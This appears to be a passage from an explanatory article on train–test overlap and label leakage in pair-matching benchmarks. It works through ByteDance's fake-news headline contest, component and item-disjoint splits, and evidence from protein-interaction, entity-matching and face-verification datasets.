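The override changes an answer only when the classifier's prediction contradicts the rules, so if it stopped at every contradiction, it would never change anything. An isolated contradiction may well be the classifier's mistake. But if the classifier rejects most of the pairs between two parts of a cluster, and only one training label connects those parts, that label is more likely to be wrong than the predictions. A contestant could check for this pattern before overriding anything, using only the training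 labels and the classifier's predictions.

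## Whether the overlap would exist in use, and how to split the data

A chain of labels helps classify a pair only if those labels are already available. In ByteDance's contest, Yang and colleagues had them for 6,888 test pairs because the headlines in those pairs also appeared in the training set. Whether ByteDance would have them in use depends on when it needs to classify the pair.

### What ByteDance knows about a new headline

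According to WSDM, ByteDance compares every new article with its database of known fakes before publication, and a person checks each apparent match. Suppose the database contains A and B, the first two garlic headlines from the earlier example, labelled as making the same claim, and D, an unrelated fake about a cinema. ByteDance then receives headline C, "Garlic drink at bedtime, and the mayor wakes up well".

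As with a new question on Quora, the rules can't label A–C, B–C or C–D until someone has compared C with a known fake. A larger database doesn't help, because its labels only cover pairs of old headlines.

The table shows what follows in each case.

| What has happened | What follows for the new headline |
|---|---|
| It has just arrived | nothing |
| A person has confirmed that it repeats a known fake | it matches every other version of that fake |
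| A person has found that it does not match a known fake | it matches no other version of that fake |
| It repeats, word for word, a headline that someone checked earlier | it gets all the earlier headline's labels |

A confirmed match comes too late to help, because ByteDance can already withdraw the article.

A rejected match is more useful. Suppose the classifier flags a harmless headline about a garlic festival because it resembles B, and a person rejects the match. If the database contains 20 versions of the garlic story, the negative rule rejects the other 19, so nobody has to check them. The task description in *ACM WSDM Cup 2019* calls both the accuracy and the efficiency of the process crucial, so this saving could matter. But one mistaken rejection would clear the article against all 20 versions.

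Known labels can also help before anyone has checked C. Since A and B make the same claim, C should match both or neither. Suppose the classifier gives A–C a 60% probability and B–C 90%. Multiplying the probabilities and leaving out the impossible combinations gives

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 93%

for a match with both. That is probably too confident, because the classifier's errors on the two pairs may have a common cause. But the calculation needs no label for C, so ByteDance could use it on every new article.

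The overlap in the contest was therefore partly realistic. Known fakes would recur in use, since ByteDance keeps them in its database, but new headlines would not already have labels, at least when the company first has to decide about them. The unrealistic part of the overlap may have helped the classifier as well as the rules, which would partly explain why Yang and colleagues' classifier did better than usual on the pairs the rules could apply to.

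### Matching the split to the use

Test data should therefore have the same overlap with the training data as the data the system will receive in use. Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of leakage allows this, because it excludes dependence that would also exist in the setting the claim is about.

| Use | Overlap to expect | Split that copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing new articles with a database of known fakes | the known fake is usually familiar, the new headline is not | hold out new headlines with all their pairs |
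| Finishing one fixed catalogue after staff have labelled some of its pairs | both records are often familiar | random pairs |
| Matching records of companies that nobody has labelled before | neither record is familiar | item-disjoint or component split |

ByteDance would also add fake headlines to its database between rounds of training, so some pairs would contain two headlines the classifier had not been trained on. Training on older headlines and testing on later ones would reproduce the mix of familiar and new headlines found in use, without anyone having to estimate it.

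The split should match expected use in the amount of labelled data as well as in overlap. A test with far more labelled data than the user will have can be misleading even if no item appears on both sides. Pavani and colleagues kept all records of the same entity on one side of the split, and also limited training to 10,000 records because labels are expensive in practice. For one collection of 194,000 music records, that meant training on about 5% of the data.

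### Three ways to split twelve pairs

The six headlines from the start form a single connected graph, so a component split can't divide them. Three more invented headlines make a comparison possible:

- G: "Bottle with letter from 1911 washes up at lighthouse"
- H: "Lighthouse keeper finds 1911 message in a bottle"
- I: "Lighthouse to get a new lamp"

G–H is a match, while G–I and H–I are non-matches. With the nine earlier pairs, which now all have labels, this makes twelve pairs in two components.

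A random split might put A–C, D–F and G–I in the test set. All the headlines in these pairs also occur in training pairs, and each test pair completes a triangle whose other two labels are in the training set. The rules can label all three test pairs.

For an item-disjoint split, we could reserve D, E and F for the test set. The test pairs are then D–E, D–F and E–F. Pairs A–F, B–E and C–D have one headline on each side of the split, so we have to discard them. For a component split, we put G, H and I in the test set with their three pairs, and no pair crosses the split.

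| Split | Training pairs | Test pairs | Discarded pairs | Test pairs the rules can label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Item-disjoint | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Component | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both strict splits prevent label inference, because any chain to a test item needs a labelled pair containing that item, and neither training set has one. The splits differ in how they treat pairs that join a training item to a test item. All three discarded pairs are non-matches, as they always will be when a split keeps each story whole, because matches only occur within stories. Non-matches make up seven of the twelve pairs overall but only two of the six in the training set.

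A split that divides a story also discards matches. Suppose we had reserved B and C for the test set. A would stay in training, and we would discard A–B and A–C. The test pair B–C would share no headline with the training set, but the classifier would already have been trained on the same story. A component split avoids this when a chain of pairs connects the headlines. It can't detect that two headlines are about the same story if no such chain connects them.

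### Familiar and unfamiliar proteins

Most of the evidence on how much overlap affects scores comes from biology, where researchers train classifiers to predict whether two proteins bind to each other. Binding is not transitive, so a pair's label can't be inferred from the labels of other pairs. Any benefit from overlap must therefore come from what a classifier learns about individual proteins or ones like them.

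In *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, Park and Marcotte (2012) sorted test pairs into three classes by whether the training set contained both proteins (C1), only one (C2) or neither (C3). They tested seven prediction methods of different designs on yeast and human data. Every method's results differed significantly between the classes, and pairs with proteins from the training set tended to be much easier to predict.

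They then compared the makeup of random test sets with that of all 240.8 million possible pairs of human proteins. In the full set of pairs, they counted a protein as familiar if a public database listed a reliable interaction for it.

| Familiar proteins in the pair | Random test sets | All possible human pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | over 99% | 19.2% |
| One | under 1%, together with neither | 49.2% |
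| Neither | under 1%, together with one | 31.6% |

The last column is what we would expect if about 44% of human proteins were familiar, since 0.44² is about 19%. Suppose a method is right on 90% of pairs with two familiar proteins, 70% of pairs with one and 55% of pairs with none. A random split would give a score of about 90%, but its average accuracy over all human pairs would be 69%.

A random split is still suitable for some purposes. A biologist who wants to fill gaps among well-studied proteins needs only the figure for familiar pairs, and Park and Marcotte accept a random split for that purpose if the researchers state the limitation. For other purposes, they recommend reporting each class separately. When the two items are of different kinds, such as a drug and a protein, there are four classes, because it matters which of the two is familiar. In ByteDance's task, which is of this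 kind, the fake is usually familiar and the headline unfamiliar.

One familiar item is enough to inflate a score, as the baselines for drugs and their targets showed. *Democratizing protein language models with parameter-efficient fine-tuning* (2024) gives the example of a "hub" protein with so many interactions that a model can predict an interaction for every pair that contains it. In ByteDance's data, a classifier could similarly learn that most headlines paired with a certain fake headline repeat it. Whether most would still repeat it in use depends on how the company picks the pairs to compare.

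#### What remained without the overlap

In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) investigated why neural networks seemed to predict interactions so well from protein sequences, with reported accuracies typically between 95% and 99%. They retrained six such networks on seven datasets and compared them with simpler methods.

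In one experiment, they randomly rearranged which proteins interacted in the training set, but kept each protein's number of interactions roughly the same. The rearranged pairs had no biological meaning, yet some networks still scored up to 97% on the unchanged test set. These networks must have relied mainly on how often each protein interacts.

In one human dataset, about 87% of the interacting test pairs and 86% of the others contained a protein whose training labels were almost all of one kind. A program that classified all of these pairs correctly and guessed on the rest would score 86.5% plus half of 13.5%, or 93.25%. Bernett and colleagues found that most methods scored close to this.

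In another experiment, they divided the proteins into two blocks, with as little sequence similarity between the blocks as possible. After training on pairs within one block, every method did little or no better than chance on pairs within the other. The smaller training sets, about half the usual size, can't be the main reason, since training on a similar number of pairs with one protein from each block gave excellent results. In that case, the test proteins had already appeared in the training pairs.

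This experiment removed similar proteins as well as identical ones, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing each. But removing only identical items might have left much of the problem, since a near-copy can reveal almost as much as an exact copy. The same would apply to headlines that differ by a word.

Bernett and colleagues also released a larger dataset, split into three parts that share no proteins and have little similarity between their proteins. The best method they tried on it scored 56%, where guessing gives 50%. Reim, Hartebrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction plateau*, then tested newer models on the same data, using ESM-2, a language model for protein sequences, to turn each protein into numbers. One older network rose from 53% to 63% with these inputs, and the best model reached 64.5%. More elaborate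 designs made little difference.

The strict test lowered every method's score, but it also showed an improvement of about ten points that would have been hard to see on the old benchmarks, where simple methods already scored above 90%.

Even this dataset contains some similarity. An *Addendum* (2026) to the paper on DataSAIL, a program for splitting data, reports a similarity leakage score of 0.36 for the dataset, compared with 0.05 for a split made by DataSAIL. Some of the remaining 15 points above chance could come from that similarity, but we can't tell from the score how many.

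### Familiar records in product and publication data

Entity matching, the task of finding records that describe the same thing, is closer to headline matching because the relation is transitive. In *TRL-BENCH*, Pang, Jian and colleagues (2026) checked 16 entity-matching datasets. Almost no pairs occurred in both the training and test sets, but individual records often did. In 11 of the 16 datasets, more than half of the test records from both tables also occurred in training or validation pairs.

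| Dataset | Familiar test records, first table | Familiar test records, second table |
|---|---|---|
| Abt-Buy (products) | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| DBLP-Scholar (publications) | 95.8% | 69.5% |
| iTunes-Amazon (songs) | 25.0% | 15.1% |
| WDC, small training set (products) | 22.0% | 21.5% |
| WDC, largest training set (products) | 75.0% | 70.8% |

The 16 datasets come from only nine collections. Four are versions of others with errors added to the records, and another four are different sizes of the WDC product data.

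Overlap also makes it harder to measure the value of more training data in WDC. All four sizes have 4,398 test pairs, but the share of test records that also appear in the training set more than triples as the training set grows. If a classifier does better with the largest training set, part of the improvement may come from having seen more of the test records rather than from learning more about products in general.

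#### A stricter test and its effect on the scores

Pang, Jian and colleagues then kept only the test pairs in which neither record was familiar. That left six datasets with too few pairs, or too few of one label, to use. On the other ten, they compared 14 models that convert each record into a list of numbers, from which a small classifier predicts each pair's label. The table shows F-measures for GTE, a general text model, and TransTab, which learns from the data tables themselves. These two models had ranked highest on the product data and the altered datasets.

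| Dataset | Pairs left | GTE, full test | GTE, strict test | TransTab, full test | TransTab, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Google | 50 | 0.310 | 0.700 | 0.281 | 0.636 |
| Walmart-Amazon | 105 | 0.199 | 0.389 | 0.169 | 0.401 |
| iTunes-Amazon | 70 | 0.665 | 0.565 | 0.574 | 0.493 |
| WDC, small | 2,718 | 0.313 | 0.289 | 0.402 | 0.264 |
| WDC, largest | 577 | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.401 | 0.190 |

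The F-measure depends heavily on the share of matches, and 74% of the 50 remaining Amazon-Google pairs match. A program that always answered "match" would score 0.85 on them, well above both models, but only 0.18 on a test set where a tenth of the pairs match. The first two rows therefore don't show that unfamiliar records are easier to match.

The models ranked in almost the same order on the full and strict tests, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across the ten datasets, where 1 would mean the same order. Pang, Jian and colleagues conclude that the overlap doesn't alter their comparison between families of models.

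That is reassuring about the overall ranking but not about which model comes first. On all four sizes of the WDC data, TransTab had the higher F-measure on the full test and GTE on the strict test. Swapping the top two of 14 models lowers a perfect rank correlation only to 0.996, so the correlation can easily stay high when the top model changes. The strict scores come from a single training run, but the reversal appears at every size.

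These models may also have had less chance than others to benefit from familiar records, because only the small classifier learned from the labelled pairs and the model that produced the numbers stayed fixed. A large model that adjusts all its parameters to the training pairs could probably memorise more about each record.

### What stricter splits cost

An item-disjoint split can waste a lot of data. If we reserve a random fifth of the items for testing and the pairs are unrelated to that choice, both items are in the test group for 4% of the pairs and in the training group for 64%. We have to discard the other 32%. With examples of three items, such as two drugs and a type of cancer cell, we could use only 0.8% for testing and would have to discard 48%.

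Ahmadian and colleagues object to such splits partly for this reason. They add that some methods follow connections in the graph, so they can't make predictions about an item with no connections to the training data. Their balanced test sets allow familiar items but would not stop the override, because a chain of labels can determine an answer however well balanced the items are.

A component split discards nothing, but it can fail when most items belong to one component. If someone paired items at random, with each item in two pairs on average, about 80% of the items would be in a single component. With an average of three pairs per item, 94% would be. Real pairs are usually more clustered, which keeps components smaller, but a few links between clusters can join them.

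Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, measured this in six collections of instructions and similar documents. It makes sense to keep two passages on the same side of a split if they have nearly the same wording or come from the same document. Together, though, these two rules can link many passages. If the step "unplug the device" occurs in hundreds of repair guides, it connects all those guides, and the rest of their steps must then stay on the same side too.

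| Collection | Largest component, similar wording only | Same document only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial (government services) | 1.3% | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| MyFixit (repair guides) | 0.2% | 0.06% | 41.6% |
| Human Know-How (how-to articles) | 0.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| WIQA (descriptions of processes) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

In the two collections not shown, the largest component contained about 10% of the passages. Zheng and Xu chose the six collections knowing that MyFixit had this problem, so two in six is not an estimate of how common the problem is. They also credit Guvenilir and Doğan, who studied drugs and their targets, with earlier finding a giant component that prevented a split.

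For Doc2Dial, a component split would leave about 380 of 31,602 passages for the other side of the split. Such a split is more feasible for MyFixit than Zheng and Xu's criteria suggest. We could put the component with 41.6% of the passages in the training set and build a test set from the rest, but the test set would then contain no guides from the most connected part of the collection.

The number of components matters as well as their size. Zheng and Xu calculate an effective number,

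N = 1 / Σ pⱼ²,

where pⱼ is the share of passages in component j. Ten equal components give N = 10. MyFixit has 5,375 components but an effective number of only 5.8, because one is so large. A test set with few effective components has few independent topics, however many pairs it contains. The headline dataset by Laban and colleagues, for instance, keeps each news timeline whole and uses two of its ten for testing. A model that happens to suit the Brazilian dam disaster and the Wikileaks trials could score unusually well.

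A compromise for pair datasets is to build the components from the matches alone, put each component on one side of the split, and discard the non-matches that cross it. Non-matches are easy to replace, because two items from different components almost always form a new one. But the replacements have to resemble the non-matches that occur in use, and choosing them can introduce a new shortcut.

### Shortcuts that survive a clean split

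*Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) describes such a shortcut in a benchmark built from US government contracts. The task is to decide whether two company records belong to the same corporate family, as a subsidiary and its parent do. Gupta grouped families that shared a company or a name, then assigned each whole group to training, validation or test. The program that builds the dataset stops if any family, company or name appears in more than one split.

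In an earlier version, each match paired a subsidiary with its parent, and each non-match paired two subsidiaries. Many parents are holding companies that never sell to the government, so their records had no address. If both records in a pair had an address, the pair was therefore almost certainly a non-match. A model given the address fields reached an F-measure of 88% on the hardest pairs, whose names share no distinctive word, without learning anything about ownership.

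Gupta removed the shortcut by making the non-matches from each subsidiary and the parent of another family. In the final version, the best of five methods that compare names finds fewer than 5% of the matches among the hardest pairs. The size of the original effect is uncertain, because Gupta elsewhere attributes a score of 88% on these pairs to the large share of matches among them. But the mechanism is clear, and no split could have prevented the effect, because the same procedure had produced the pairs on both sides of the split.

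Pairing features remain useful for the same reason. If questions that share partners tend to be duplicates throughout a dataset, a classifier can learn this from the training components and apply it to test components whose questions it has never seen. A component split keeps every pair, so the counts remain as informative as before. An item-disjoint split changes some counts by discarding pairs, but the pattern may remain. Removing the pattern requires changing how pairs enter the dataset or, as Zhang and colleagues did, reweighting them.

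A field can also reveal the label directly. In the WDC product data, Pang, Jian and colleagues found a column that gave each product's group number. Predicting a match whenever two records had the same number was right 99.5% of the time and found 99.6% of the matches. They deleted the column before testing any model. Splitting the data by group would not have helped, because a program can compare the two numbers even for groups that are not in its training data.

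### Scoring each kind of information separately

One split can't represent every use, so some benchmarks specify what information a system may use and compare only systems that were allowed the same information. Laban and colleagues define three challenges for their headline dataset. In one, the system sees only the two headlines. In another, it also sees their publication dates. In the third, it may use anything else about the articles, such as the full text, the author or the news source.

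Dates need separate treatment because they are very informative. Matching headlines appeared within four days of each other 98% of the time. A news site always has the date, so using it is legitimate. But a score that relies on dates is a weaker measure of how well a system understands headlines.

*Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a collection of 13,233 photographs, applies this approach to transitivity. The task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. In the original protocol, Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2007) put different people in the training and test sets, so no chain of training labels can connect the two photographs in a test pair. They also require a program to classify each test pair as if no other test images existed, so it may not count how often a test image occurs or combine predictions for several test pairs.

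Within the training set, the protocol lets researchers infer new matches from known pairs that share a photograph. If photographs 1 and 2 match, and so do 2 and 3, a researcher may add 1 and 3 to the training data as a match. But if the known matches are 10 with 12 and 42 with 50, only the person's name reveals that all four photographs show the same person. Researchers may use names to create further pairs under the "unrestricted" rules, but not under the "image-restricted" rules.

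The protocol thus lets the positive rule add training examples but prevents its use on test pairs. It treats inference as legitimate, and separates results by the labels used for the inference so that a method with access to names isn't compared with one that has only a list of pairs.

The number of distinctions grew as researchers found other sources of information. In *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, an update of the rules, Huang and Learned-Miller (2014) define six categories based on whether a method uses match labels, names, or data from outside the collection. They bar even unlabelled videos from the categories that exclude outside information about identity, because following a face from one frame to the next reveals matching pairs. In the category without any labels, a method may not use the fact that about half the pairs match. By that standard, the Quora contestants who adjusted their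 predictions to the share of duplicates in the test set were using label information.

A contest like ByteDance's could report separate scores for headlines that have just arrived and for headlines that a person has already compared with a known fake. The override could compete in the second category, where the labels it uses would be available in practice. The organisers could enforce the split by withholding all labels for the new headlines. Other restrictions, such as those in the face protocol, are harder to enforce. Its test photographs and their labels are public, so it relies on researchers to declare what they used.
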